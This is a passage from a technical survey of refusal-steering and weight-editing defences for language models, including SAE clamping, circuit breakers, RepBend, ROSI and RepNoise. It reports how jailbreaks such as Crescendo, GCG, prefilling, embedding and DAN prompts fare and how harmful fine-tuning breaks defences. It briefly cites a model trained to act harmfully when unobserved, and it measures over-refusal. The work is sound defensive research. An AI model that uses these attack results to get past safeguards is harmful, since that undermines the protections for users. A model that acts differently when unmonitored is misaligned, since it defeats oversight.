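The feature clearly controls refusal, but it separates safe from unsafe prompts badly. At a value of 10, refusal of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose by 32 percentage points and refusal of safe ones by 35. At 12, the increases were 38 and 62 points. The lower value worked better than attention steering because it blocked about as many unsafe prompts with fewer mistaken refusals. The system prompt preserved the model's knowledge and mathematics almost completely, but it too made the model refuse more than half of the safe XSTest prompts.

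The steered model's test scores fell because it gave wrong answers. The team found no case in which it refused a benchmark question, so over-refusal doesn't explain the drop. On MMLU, where each question has four options, the model chose option C far more often than any other. Accuracy fell in every subject area, including mathematics.

To test whether refusal was responsible for the lower test scores, the team clamped the philosophy feature instead. Clamping it could lower the scores even more than clamping the refusal feature did, and the model's output credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from forcing a feature to a high value, whatever the feature represents. The researchers could not explain the mechanism, but they suggest that a larger SAE might contain narrower features and allow more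 precise steering.

They also tested Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and works towards a harmful request over several messages. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Treatment | Average of five topics | Molotov cocktails | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 87.6% | 79.8% |
| System prompt | 29.4% | 96.6% | 7.8% |
| Attention steering | 67.7% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
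| Feature at 10 | 42.7% | 76.2% | 41.4% |
| Feature at 12 | 32.6% | 45.5% | 40.4% |

On average, the system prompt did slightly better than the stronger clamp, without the loss of accuracy. The system prompt failed completely on Molotov cocktails, where the clamp had its greatest advantage. The candidate features came from a prompt on that same topic, but the clamp also halved the success rate on malware, so its effect isn't confined to Molotov cocktails.

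A shorter experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, with a different SAE and a value of 2.5, gave a better trade-off on WildGuard. Refusal of unsafe prompts rose from 59.8% to 80.0% and refusal of safe ones from 3.1% to 11.9%, while the MMLU score fell from 68.0% to 59.1%. The paper reports 60.65% for both the steered model's refusal of safe XSTest prompts and GSM8K accuracy, so one of the two figures is probably a copying error.

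O'Brien and colleagues propose limiting the damage by steering only when a separate prompt classifier is uncertain whether a request is safe. This gate, similar to those in CAST and SafeSwitch, would leave most ordinary requests unsteered. It would also make the method depend on labelled data again, because developers usually train such classifiers on labelled prompts.

### Using the model's own neurons

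An SAE adds features to a model that already has many small units of its own. The MLP in each layer consists of neurons, 14,336 per layer in Llama 3.1 8B, and its output is a sum over them:

MLP(x) = Σ aⱼ(x) wⱼ

Each neuron has a fixed output vector wⱼ and an activation aⱼ(x), a single number that depends on the current token. In Llama and similar models, this number is the product of a gate term, which is close to zero for most inputs, and a second term that can be positive or negative. A neuron works like a small steering vector whose strength is set by its activation. To steer with it, an operator adds a multiple of wⱼ to the residual stream regardless of the input.

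Researchers had mostly avoided interpreting individual neurons because a single neuron often fires on several unrelated kinds of text, which makes its meaning hard to identify. SAEs became popular partly as a way around this problem. Two studies in November 2026 argued that neurons are easier to interpret than this suggests. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that they are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

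The other study, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), looked at both when a neuron fires and what it adds to the residual stream. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", which an automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

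An operator has to check the sign of w, as with a principal component. The "John" neuron has a negative activation whenever its gate is open, so the model adds −w. Adding w instead would push the model away from "John".

In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons for detection and steering without labelled examples. For each neuron, they used the passages on which it fires most strongly, an automated description, and a readout from the J-lens. The J-lens (short for Jacobian lens) translates a vector inside the model into the words that vector makes the model more likely to produce. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search then picked the neurons that matched the target concept. Because the J-lens reads each neuron's output vector, this procedure partly avoids the weakness of descriptions that cover only when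 a unit is active.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. A neuron could therefore be a useful start for building a gate when no labelled prompts exist, but a trained classifier would usually be better once they do.

This approach needs neither a contrast set nor SAE training, but it still needs unlabelled text to find the passages that activate each neuron most strongly. What counts as harmful now depends on how a person describes the target concept and how an agent or search matches neurons to it. Neither the description nor the readout provides a steering strength, and an operator still needs safe and unsafe prompts to measure over-refusal.

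*Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space* (Makwana, 2026) went further and used only words. Makwana ran the J-lens in reverse on Qwen3 1.7B to turn a few tokens related to a concept into a steering vector. This worked well for simple behaviours, such as answering in capital letters. For complex behaviours that a few words can't capture, the vectors were brittle and could make the model hallucinate. Words such as "sorry" and "cannot" are common in refusals but carry little information about which requests the model should refuse, so a vector built from them would probably cause the same over-refusal as plain steering.

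### Optimising a vector on one example

An operator can also treat the vector itself as something to train. The operator chooses a harmful prompt and a suitable refusal, then searches for the vector v that maximises

log P(refusal | harmful prompt, x + v)

where x + v means that v is added to the activations at one layer. The search starts from a small random vector. At each step, the operator calculates how the log-probability would change if each entry of v changed slightly, and moves v in the direction that increases it. The model's weights stay fixed. A limit on the length of v prevents the search from simply making the push larger and larger.

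The method can use very few training examples because v has only as many entries as one activation, 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B. It also optimises the behaviour directly, whereas a difference in means only describes how two groups of activations differ. This is an advantage when there are enough examples. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, points to evidence that vectors fitted this way steer better than differences in means and preserve the quality of the output.

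A vector optimised on one example may not work on other prompts. Researchers tested this on a model trained to choose harmful actions when a prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. They optimised each vector on one example and applied it to a separate test set. Subtracting the best vector changed 83% of the model's harmful choices to harmless ones, and only about 1% of its harmless choices to harmful ones. How well a vector worked depended on the example used to optimise it.

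Published one-example tests on refusal have mostly been attempts to weaken it, and their results also varied greatly from one example to another. They show that a single example can be enough to influence refusal, but not that a vector optimised to strengthen refusal would leave responses to harmless prompts unchanged. The objective above does not penalise such changes, because it includes no harmless prompt.

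One-example vectors also point in very different directions depending on the example, even when they have similar effects, so an operator can't judge one by comparing it with another. The operator can instead optimise several and test each on a few validation prompts. The differences in means that Joad and colleagues computed were far more stable from sample to sample.

This method reduces the contrast set to one prompt and one desired answer, but that pair is still a labelled example. The validation prompts need labels too. If 20 of them are enough to reject the bad vectors, the total is far below the 250 that O'Brien and colleagues used, but a set that small would detect only severe over-refusal.

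### SafeSteer: sorted examples without matched pairs

Ghosh and colleagues remove a different requirement. Some earlier methods need matched pairs, in which every unsafe example has a safe counterpart on the same topic. SafeSteer, the method that Ghosh and colleagues propose, can use one general collection of safe text for every category of harm. For a category such as hate speech, the steering vector is

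ω = average(safe) − average(unsafe, this category)

They record the output of the attention step, averaged over all tokens, and add mω to the same step while the model writes its answer, where m sets the steering strength. The vector ω points towards safe text rather than refusal. For example, when asked for the easiest way to win a fight, the unsteered model suggested killing the opponent, while the steered model recommended fighting fairly.

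To test whether matched pairs matter, the team combined harmful questions from CatQA with harmless counterparts written by GPT-4 in one version and with ordinary instructions from Alpaca in the other. The table shows the share of unsafe answers before and after steering, as judged by GPT-4.

| Model and category | With written counterparts | With Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, adult content | 70% → 60% | 70% → 60% |
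| Llama 2 7B, hate and violence | 80% → 65% | 80% → 0% |
| Llama 2 7B, physical harm | 80% → 55% | 80% → 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, adult content | 87.5% → 0% | 87.5% → 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, hate and violence | 92.5% → 0% | 92.5% → 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, physical harm | 80% → 0% | 80% → 0% |

General safe text did at least as well in every row. It also preserved coherence better on Llama 3. For hate and violence, the coherence score fell from 2.95 to 2.73 with Alpaca, but from 2.97 to 1.87 with the written counterparts. The effect was stronger on Llama 2, possibly because a vector built from unrelated safe text also moves the model away from the topic of the harmful questions.

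The zero scores should be read with some caution. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 test questions per category, and a method that failed on 5% of questions would still score zero on such a test fairly often. The paper also reports results for whichever layer worked best. The BeaverTails tests were larger, with 150 to 200 prompts per category. On these, steering cut Llama 3's unsafe answers from 80.1% to 0.67% for child abuse, from 85.3% to 3.3% for terrorism and organised crime, and from 61.3% to 2.9% for hate speech. Steering worked much less well on Llama 2, leaving 32% to 58% of answers unsafe. Coherence fell for both models in all three categories.

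The team tried to improve the vectors by pruning. They calculated the differences between individual safe and unsafe activations, discarded the shorter half and averaged the rest. They reasoned that a small difference suggests the model has barely separated the harm from the topic. They also computed vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained for safety, and used them to steer Llama 2 7B. This made the answers more helpful, but the improvement relies on the human judgements behind Meta's safety training. Another refinement keeps only the safe examples whose responses contain a refusal, which reintroduces labels on responses.

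On Llama 2 7B Chat, the team compared SafeSteer with two methods that use paired or specially formatted examples. For child-abuse prompts, SafeSteer's answers scored 3.16 for helpfulness on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 4, compared with 3.10 for the unsteered model and 2.71 and 1.91 for the other two methods. For terrorism prompts, SafeSteer scored 3.03, which was higher than the other two methods but lower than the unsteered model's 3.30. Because the chat model was already fairly safe, this experiment compares the quality of answers and provides little evidence about which method prevents more harm.

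The preprint, *SafeSteer*, says that the method has no "hard requirement" for paired safe data, which is more accurate than the published paper's description of it as "eliminating the need for contrastive safe data". For BeaverTails, the team used 1,500 unsafe examples for each of three categories and 1,500 general safe ones, 6,000 in all. That is nearly 19 times as many labelled examples as Arditi and colleagues used, so a method without pairs doesn't necessarily use fewer labels.

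The category labels also matter when the vectors are applied. In these tests, the researchers knew the category of each prompt and could apply the matching vector. Without those labels, a deployed service would have to apply one vector to every prompt or use a classifier to choose among them. The preprint advises against relying on SafeSteer as the only safety filter, because prompts in some categories still produce unsafe answers.

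## Training the change into the model's weights

Steering changes the model's activations every time the model runs. An operator can instead change the weights once so that the model produces the altered activations itself. The model then runs on ordinary serving software, with no hooks or added computation. But the refusal policy is fixed until someone changes the weights again, so if users complain about over-refusal, the operator can't lower a steering strength or adjust a gate.

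Most of these methods train the model by gradient descent, as SFT and DPO do, but they set targets for its activations as well as its words. They usually use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a weight matrix W fixed during training and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. Adding BA to W after training gives a model of the original size.

### Circuit breakers

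Jailbreaks take many forms, but a successful one has to produce activations associated with harmful text. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned that disrupting those activations should also stop unanticipated attacks.

Their training data consists of two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which the team generated with a model that does not refuse. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous. Let h be the original model's activation at some layer and token, and h′ the activation of the model in training on the same text. The two losses are

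L_harmful = max(0, cos(h, h′)), on the circuit breaker set

L_retain = ‖h − h′‖, on the retain set

The harmful loss starts at 1, because h′ equals h before training, and falls to zero once the two are at right angles. If h is (3, 4), the loss is zero when h′ is (4, −3), (−4, 3), or a longer vector in either direction. The loss pushes the activation away from its original direction without specifying a new one, so the model often lapses into incoherent text where a safety-trained model would refuse. Zou and colleagues mention the refusal direction as a possible target but leave that to future work.

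At step t of T, training minimises

α(1 − t/2T) L_harmful + α(t/2T) L_retain

Training starts with only the harmful loss and ends with both losses weighted equally. It took 150 steps and 20 minutes on one GPU, with the harmful loss applied at layers 10 and 20.

Models that already refuse well will refuse a plain harmful request, so the request doesn't produce the activations that the method is meant to disrupt. For these models, the team removed the requests from some examples in the circuit breaker set, leaving only the harmful answers. They also added refusals to the retain set so that training would not damage the models' existing refusals.

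The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded before and after training. GCG appends optimised text to the request. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. An embedding attack, which requires access to the model's weights, feeds the model optimised vectors in place of words.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% → 4.9% | 12.4% → 1.2% |
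| GCG | 88.7% → 11.2% | 44.5% → 2.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% → 4.9% | 84.9% → 3.3% |
| Embedding | 92.1% → 15.7% | 80.4% → 9.6% |
| Average of all ten settings | 76.7% → 9.8% | 38.1% → 3.8% |

General ability hardly changed. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, went from 8.05 to 8.00. The prefilling result shows that circuit breakers have an advantage over gates such as CAST, which check only the prompt. Circuit breakers change how the model processes harmful text wherever it occurs, including in the middle of an answer.

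Protection depended on which kinds of harm the training set covered. Zou and colleagues trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm, and each model was most robust on its own category. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, protected better against other kinds of harm than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime.

In a test of 500 real, non-toxic user requests, over-refusal rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral. The effect was much larger on harder prompts. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested Zou and colleagues' released Llama model on harmless prompts from WildJailbreak that resemble jailbreaks. The model answered 52.4% of them, compared with 92.0% for the original. Its XSTest score did not fall, but XSTest was part of the retain set, so that score is weak evidence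 about other prompts.

Zou and colleagues also tested a method that leaves the weights unchanged. They trained a small probe on the same data to check every token of an answer, and replaced the answer with a refusal if any token looked harmful. They set the threshold so that over-refusal was about the same as with circuit breakers. Over five settings on Llama, harmful requests succeeded 32.6% of the time with the untreated model, 6.8% with the probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the attacks did not target it. Even so, much of the benefit seems to come from monitoring the whole answer, which an operator can do without retraining the model.

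### Representation Bending

Yousefpour and colleagues kept the idea of moving harmful activations and holding harmless ones still, but measured the movement as a distance instead of an angle. Their method, RepBend, minimises

½‖v_s‖ − α‖v_u‖ − βC + γK

Here v_s is the change h′ − h on safe text, which includes harmful requests followed by refusals, and v_u is h′ − h on harmful requests followed by harmful answers. C is the average cosine similarity between the new activations for different harmful requests. Raising C makes these activations more similar, so the model should respond similarly to all harmful requests, ideally with a refusal. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on safe text have moved from the original ones.

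The distance term, −α‖v_u‖, keeps falling as harmful activations move further away, whereas the circuit breaker loss cannot fall below zero. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* that the distance term can make the loss fall without limit, so whoever trains the model has to choose carefully when to stop. Yousefpour and colleagues also found the method sensitive to the weights of its four terms.

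RepBend cut the average success rate of eight attacks from 60.6% to 3.2% on Mistral 7B and from 34.0% to 3.1% on Llama 3 8B. The next table compares it with circuit breakers that the RepBend team trained in its own set-up. Capability is the average score on eight general benchmarks.

| Model and method | Success of five prompt-based attacks | Success of three attacks with deeper access | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | Capability |
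|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | 13.9% | 28.1% | 97.6% | 59.0 |
| Mistral 7B, RepBend | 3.5% | 2.8% | 93.6% | 57.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 2.9% | 18.0% | 89.2% | 66.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, RepBend | 3.0% | 3.3% | 89.2% | 65.9 |

On Llama, the two methods were equally good against attackers who can only write prompts. RepBend did better against GCG, prefilling and embedding attacks, which matters most for models whose weights are public and less for a service that accepts only text. On Mistral, RepBend was better against both kinds of attack.

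The effect of training on responses to harmless prompts varied between models. Gemma 2 2B answered 82.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts after training, down from 98.8%, while Qwen2.5 14B still answered 99.6%.

Simko and colleagues found a more serious loss of capability when they tested the released Llama version. Its accuracy on GSM8K had fallen from 75.4% to 49.1%, and its score on the part of TruthfulQA that requires written answers had fallen from 46.4% to 2.1%. GSM8K is also one of the eight benchmarks in Yousefpour and colleagues' capability average, which fell by only 1.2 points. A 26-point drop on one benchmark would alone lower that average by more than 3 points, so unless other scores rose, the two teams must have tested differently. Multiple-choice scores would not have revealed the problem, because the same model improved on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions.

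### Contrastive learning

Simko and colleagues replaced absolute distances with comparisons between distances. They use a triplet loss, which researchers first developed for recognising faces. It requires an activation to be closer to one reference point than to another by at least a margin m. If m̄ is the average of the new harmful activations in a training batch and d is a distance, the losses are

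L_harmful = max(0, d(h′, m̄) − d(h′, h) + m₁)

L_harmless = max(0, d(h′, h) − d(h′, m̄) + m₂)

Training pushes harmful activations away from their old positions and towards each other, while keeping harmless activations near their old positions and away from the harmful group. Neither circuit breakers nor RepBend has a term that directly separates the two groups. The full objective also includes the same divergence K that RepBend uses.

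Suppose a harmful activation is 2 units from m̄ and 4 units from its old position, with a margin of 3. The loss is 2 − 4 + 3 = 1, so training continues to move it. Once it is 5 units from its old position and still 2 units from m̄, the loss is zero and training stops pushing it further away.

A second version adds adversarial training. While the model learns, a small attack module disturbs its activations to provoke harmful answers, so the defence learns from harder examples than plain requests. The table shows results on Llama 3 8B. The GCG column reports results for REINFORCE-GCG, a stronger variant, on 80 harmful requests. For the embedding attack, the team tried six configurations on each of 41 requests and counted the most harmful result.

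| Method | GCG variant | Embedding, HarmBench judge | Embedding, StrongREJECT judge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 100% | 90.2% | 75.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| RepBend | 11.3% | 73.2% | 39.0% | 49.1% |
| Triplet | 0% | 65.9% | 12.2% | 74.3% |
| Triplet, adversarial | 3.8% | 75.6% | 4.9% | 74.9% |

The triplet method was the most robust, and it preserved almost all of the model's mathematical ability. Its plain version did better against GCG attacks, blocking all of them, while its adversarial version did better against embedding attacks, though StrongREJECT counted only five successful requests against the plain version and two against the adversarial one.

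The two judges give very different results for the embedding attacks. Simko and colleagues attribute this to HarmBench's classifier, which often marks an answer as harmful because of its opening words even when the rest is nonsense. Models with circuit breakers tend to produce such answers, so the attack success rate against them depends heavily on whether a harmful opening followed by gibberish counts as a success. The rate also depends on the number of attempts. Zou and colleagues reported 9.6% for embedding attacks on circuit breakers using HarmBench's judge, while the best of six attempts gave 90.2% with the same judge.

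The adversarial version needs up to 12 hours on one GPU. Mistral 7B remained more vulnerable than Llama. The main experiments do not measure over-refusal, but Simko and colleagues warn that their models may become incoherent when they mistake a harmless request for a harmful one, which is worse for the user than a polite refusal.

### ROSI: writing the refusal direction into the weights

Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI) needs no gradient training. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, compute r̂, a difference in means scaled to length one, from 50 harmful and 50 harmless instructions. They then change every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, including the output matrices of the attention steps and the MLPs:

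W′ = W + α r̂ w̄ᵀ

Here w̄ is the average of W's rows and α sets the strength. For an input u, the new output is

W′u = Wu + α(w̄·u) r̂

Because w̄ is the average row of W, w̄·u is the average of the entries of the original output Wu. ROSI therefore adds a vector along the refusal direction, and the vector's size depends on that average.

ROSI pushes towards refusal only when the entries of the original output have a positive average. For example, let W have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 4), so that w̄ = (1, 2), and let r̂ = (1, 0) and α = 0.5. For the input (1, 1), the original output is (2, 4), with an average of 3, so ROSI adds 1.5 along r̂. For the input (1, −1), the original output is (2, −4), with an average of −1, so ROSI subtracts 0.5 along r̂. Abu Shairah and colleagues justify the formula by its effect on an average input.

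AlphaSteer's matrix has the same form, but its score is close to zero on familiar harmless prompts. ROSI takes its score from the existing weights, so its formula doesn't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. We have to check the results to see whether the model's later layers make up for this.

| Model | Direct harmful requests refused | Harmful WildJailbreak prompts that succeeded | Ordinary requests answered |
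|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% → 99.1% | 14.8% → 1.8% | 99.6% → 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8% → 100% | 90.7% → 36.7% | 100% → 99.0% |
| Yi 6B | 81.3% → 99.5% | 89.4% → 44.6% | 99.6% → 97.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5% → 92.7% | 18.7% → 7.5% | 99.2% → 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 91.8% → 58.8% | 98.6% → 91.4% |

These are large gains for such a simple change, although more than a third of the WildJailbreak prompts still succeeded on Qwen2.5 7B. MMLU scores moved by at most 0.6 points on the nine models tested. Willingness to answer ordinary requests fell most in the smallest models. Those requests came from Alpaca, so an operator would still need a test such as XSTest to find out whether ROSI causes the same over-refusal as plain addition.

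Abu Shairah and colleagues also applied ROSI to Dolphin models, which their developers had fine-tuned to ignore safety rules. These models rarely refuse, so comparing harmful and harmless prompts does not yield a usable refusal direction. The researchers therefore added a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests, computed the direction, and then removed the prompt. The Dolphin version of Qwen2.5 3B refused 50.0% of direct harmful requests before ROSI and 86.0% after. With a direction computed without the system prompt, it refused only 33.6%. The Dolphin version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 100% of direct harmful requests after ROSI, but 82.3% of jailbreaks in a set of role-play prompts called DAN still succeeded, down from 90.3%.

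ROSI is the easiest of these changes to revise. An operator who has kept r̂ and the original weights can choose a new α and recompute the matrices without training. But every user of that copy still gets the same policy.

### Representation Noising: resisting harmful fine-tuning

Yousefpour and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unsafe data undoes RepBend, as it does ordinary safety training, and the model relearns harmful behaviour. This is a risk for developers who publish their weights or let customers fine-tune a model. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues tried to make such relearning harder in *Representation Noising* (2024). Their method, RepNoise, leaves refusal in ordinary use about as strong as before, so it supplements the other methods.

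RepNoise minimises

L_harmless + α L_noise − β L_harmful

L_harmless and L_harmful are the ordinary next-token prediction losses on harmless and harmful text. Subtracting L_harmful makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. L_noise measures how much the activations on harmful text differ from random noise at every layer. The method aims to remove the information that an attacker's training would build on. Ordinary safety training tends to leave that information in the model and teach the model to avoid using it.

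Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama 2 7B Chat by fine-tuning it on up to 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. A classifier scored the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1. With 10,000 examples, the unprotected model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74, and additional safety training beforehand made no difference. The RepNoise defence kept the score to 0.12 or 0.13, but without its noise term the score reached at least 0.70. The protected model scored within two points of the original on general benchmarks and learned harmless tasks equally well.

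The protection depended on changing the early layers. When the team kept the first ten layers fixed during the defence training, even the weakest attack brought the score to 0.73. Keeping layers 20 to 31 fixed had almost no effect.

RepNoise seems to generalise better across topics within one dataset than across datasets. When Rosati and colleagues left a whole category of BeaverTails, such as violence or privacy, out of training and then attacked with that category, the score stayed at or below 0.14. But the defence could fail against harmful questions from a different dataset, HEX-PHI, and it did not carry over from harmful questions to toxic text. This matters because a defender cannot know which data an attacker will use. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that the method needs paired safe and unsafe examples. Critics describe a narrower range, saying that RepNoise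 works only for the kinds of harm in its training data. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, that even minor shifts in the data can make it nearly useless.

The survey's other main criticism is that small changes in training settings can make the defence collapse. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) retested RepNoise on Llama 2 7B in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* and found that it was also sensitive to the attacker's training settings. Doubling the attacker's learning rate raised the share of the attacked model's answers that were harmful from 9.6% to 54.5%. Training for 50 passes through the data instead of 20 raised it from 15.7% to 43.4%.

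An evaluation with only a few attack settings could easily have missed this. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, 2025) warns that tests can make such defences look more durable than they are. Nguyen and colleagues' own method, BECON, flattens the harmful loss around the released weights so that each training step achieves less. It kept harmful answers to 1.0% after five passes, compared with 13.0% for RepNoise, but did worse than RepNoise after 20. After 100 passes, models protected by BECON, RepNoise or a third defence, TAR, gave harmful answers between 52% and 56% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

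## How much annotated data the methods need, and of what kind

The smallest contrast sets contain about 100 labelled examples, while ordinary safety training can use more than 100,000. These totals are hard to compare because taking a prompt already labelled harmful from a public collection is much less work than having a judge rank a pair of answers.

### Counting the examples

Two defences for vision-language models, which take images as well as text, use very little labelled data. Adding an image to a harmful request can shift the model's activations towards those of safe requests. ShiftDC, from *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025), removes the part of the shift in that direction. JRS-Rem, proposed by Wei, Li and colleagues in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026), removes the part of the shift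 that moves the model from refusing to answering.

The table compares these two with methods from earlier sections.

| Method | Examples for the direction or the training | Examples for a gate, for protecting harmless prompts or for tuning | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| JRS-Rem | 50 answered and 50 refused harmful requests | One fixed threshold for all models | The model's own responses |
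| ROSI | 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts | No gate | Harmful and harmless instruction sets |
| Difference in means (Arditi and colleagues) | 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts | 32 of each | The collection each prompt came from |
| ShiftDC | 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts | No gate | The collection each prompt came from |
| SAE feature (O'Brien and colleagues) | 1 refused prompt | 250 questions | A public safety dataset |
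| SafeSteer (Ghosh and colleagues) | 4,500 unsafe examples in three categories and 1,500 safe ones | No gate | The dataset's harm categories |
| CAST | 10,000 pairs of refusals and helpful openings | 4,050 harmful and 4,050 harmless prompts | The way the text was written |
| AlphaSteer | Up to 720 harmful prompts | 2,000 harmful and about 14,000 harmless prompts | The model's responses, and existing collections |
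| Safety training of Tülu 3 | 110,983 prompts with answers, then 63,695 with ranked answers | No gate | Existing collections, with some answers from GPT-4o |

CAST's 10,000 pairs required little labelling because Lee and colleagues combined 100 instructions with 100 typical openings, each a refusal or a helpful reply by design. The pairs also contain less information than 10,000 separate examples would. Adding more instructions would not remove any quirk that the 100 openings share. For the gate, a language model wrote 90 harmful prompts for each of 45 categories, and the team matched each prompt with a random harmless instruction.

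AlphaSteer's direction may also depend on fewer than its 720 prompts. The researchers sorted these prompts by whether the model refused or complied, then discarded refused prompts until the two groups were equal. If a model complied with only 60 of the 720, its direction would depend on 120. The 2,000 harmful prompts used to fit the matrix consist of the same 720, 280 more from WildGuardMix and 1,000 from a jailbreak collection. *AlphaSteer* reports 14,000 harmless prompts, but the parts it lists add up to 14,900: 10,000 from Alpaca, 4,000 from CoCoNot and 900 mathematics problems.

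The methods that change the weights through training differ more in the kind of data they use. ROSI needs only prompts, but circuit breakers, RepBend and the triplet method also need full harmful answers. For a new policy, these are harder to obtain than a list of forbidden questions.

### Why more examples soon stop helping

A difference in means estimates two averages, and random errors in an average shrink as the sample grows. Let n be the number of examples in each group and σ² the average squared distance between an activation and its group's mean. If the examples are independent and both groups are equally spread out, the expected squared error in r is

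2σ²/n + ‖b‖²

The vector b is the error caused by unrepresentative examples, for instance when the groups differ unintentionally in length or grammar. Collecting more prompts of the same kind reduces the first term but doesn't change b.

Suppose the correct r has length 4, σ² is 64 and b has length 1.

| Examples per group | Random error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
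| 512 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| 2,048 | 0.25 | 1.03 |

Increasing the examples per group from 128 to 2,048 takes 16 times as much labelling but reduces the total error by only 27%. Without b, the estimate from 128 examples would already have a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to the correct direction.

Real activations can behave much like this. Bodin and colleagues pooled about 10,000 refused and answered examples from seven datasets and compared the resulting vector with vectors from random draws of 128 per group. On Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity was 0.972. The small-sample vectors also steered almost as well, averaging 0.943 on a score from 0 to 1, compared with 0.950 for the vector from the whole pool. On Tülu 3 8B, the figures were 0.966 and 0.973. Wei and colleagues found that directions from ten random draws of 50 answered and 50 refused requests all closely matched the direction from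 the full dataset.

When Lee and colleagues used more examples to compute CAST's condition vector, the gate's performance also soon levelled off, while computation time kept growing in proportion to the number of examples. They suggest that steering relies on representations the model already has, so results depend more on how well the examples represent the concept than on how many there are.

The plateau can come later for other behaviours. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering a model towards a vegan persona kept improving with more contrastive examples. Vectors from larger samples worked best at higher strengths. The measured difference between the two groups shrank as the sample grew, even though steering improved. Random error would produce this shrinkage because it adds length to the estimated vector, and adds more when the sample is small. In the example above,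 the expected length is about 4.5 with 32 examples per group and 4.0 with 2,048. If the researchers did not rescale their vectors, some of the shift towards higher strengths may compensate for shorter vectors.

AlphaSteer's harmless prompts are an exception, because they have to cover every direction harmless requests use, which takes far more data than estimating an average.

Testing also needs more data than computing a direction, because over-refusal is rare in a well-tuned system. If a model refuses none of 32 harmless test prompts, its true over-refusal rate could still be as high as 9%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 harmless prompts with no refusals. An operator with ten categories who wants the 1% limit for harmless prompts close to each category needs 3,000 prompts.

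### The source matters more than the number

Bodin and colleagues tested whether the best examples are the ones used to train the model to refuse. They call a direction built from such examples a genesis vector. Tülu 3 8B suits this test because its training data is public.

Their steerability score measures how much control a direction gives. They took 100 prompts from each of five benchmarks, three harmless and two harmful, and tried many steering strengths on each prompt. On harmless prompts, the target was a refusal. On harmful prompts, the target was an answer, with the direction reversed. For each benchmark, they calculated

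range = prompts that reach the target at some strength / prompts that miss it without steering

Incoherent answers did not count. The final score is

S = ½ × (average range on harmless benchmarks) + ½ × (average range on harmful benchmarks)

A score of 1 means that for each prompt, some strength works. That strength can differ between prompts, so the score is an upper limit on control, not a forecast of how a deployed system would perform. The score also rewards a direction for making the model refuse harmless requests, which an operator would normally want to avoid.

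Each vector in the table comes from 128 refused and 128 answered examples.

| Source of the examples | In Tülu 3's training data | Score on Tülu 3 8B | Score on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| CoCoNot, unused part | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| CoCoNot, used part | Refusals only | 0.924 | 0.867 |
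| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |

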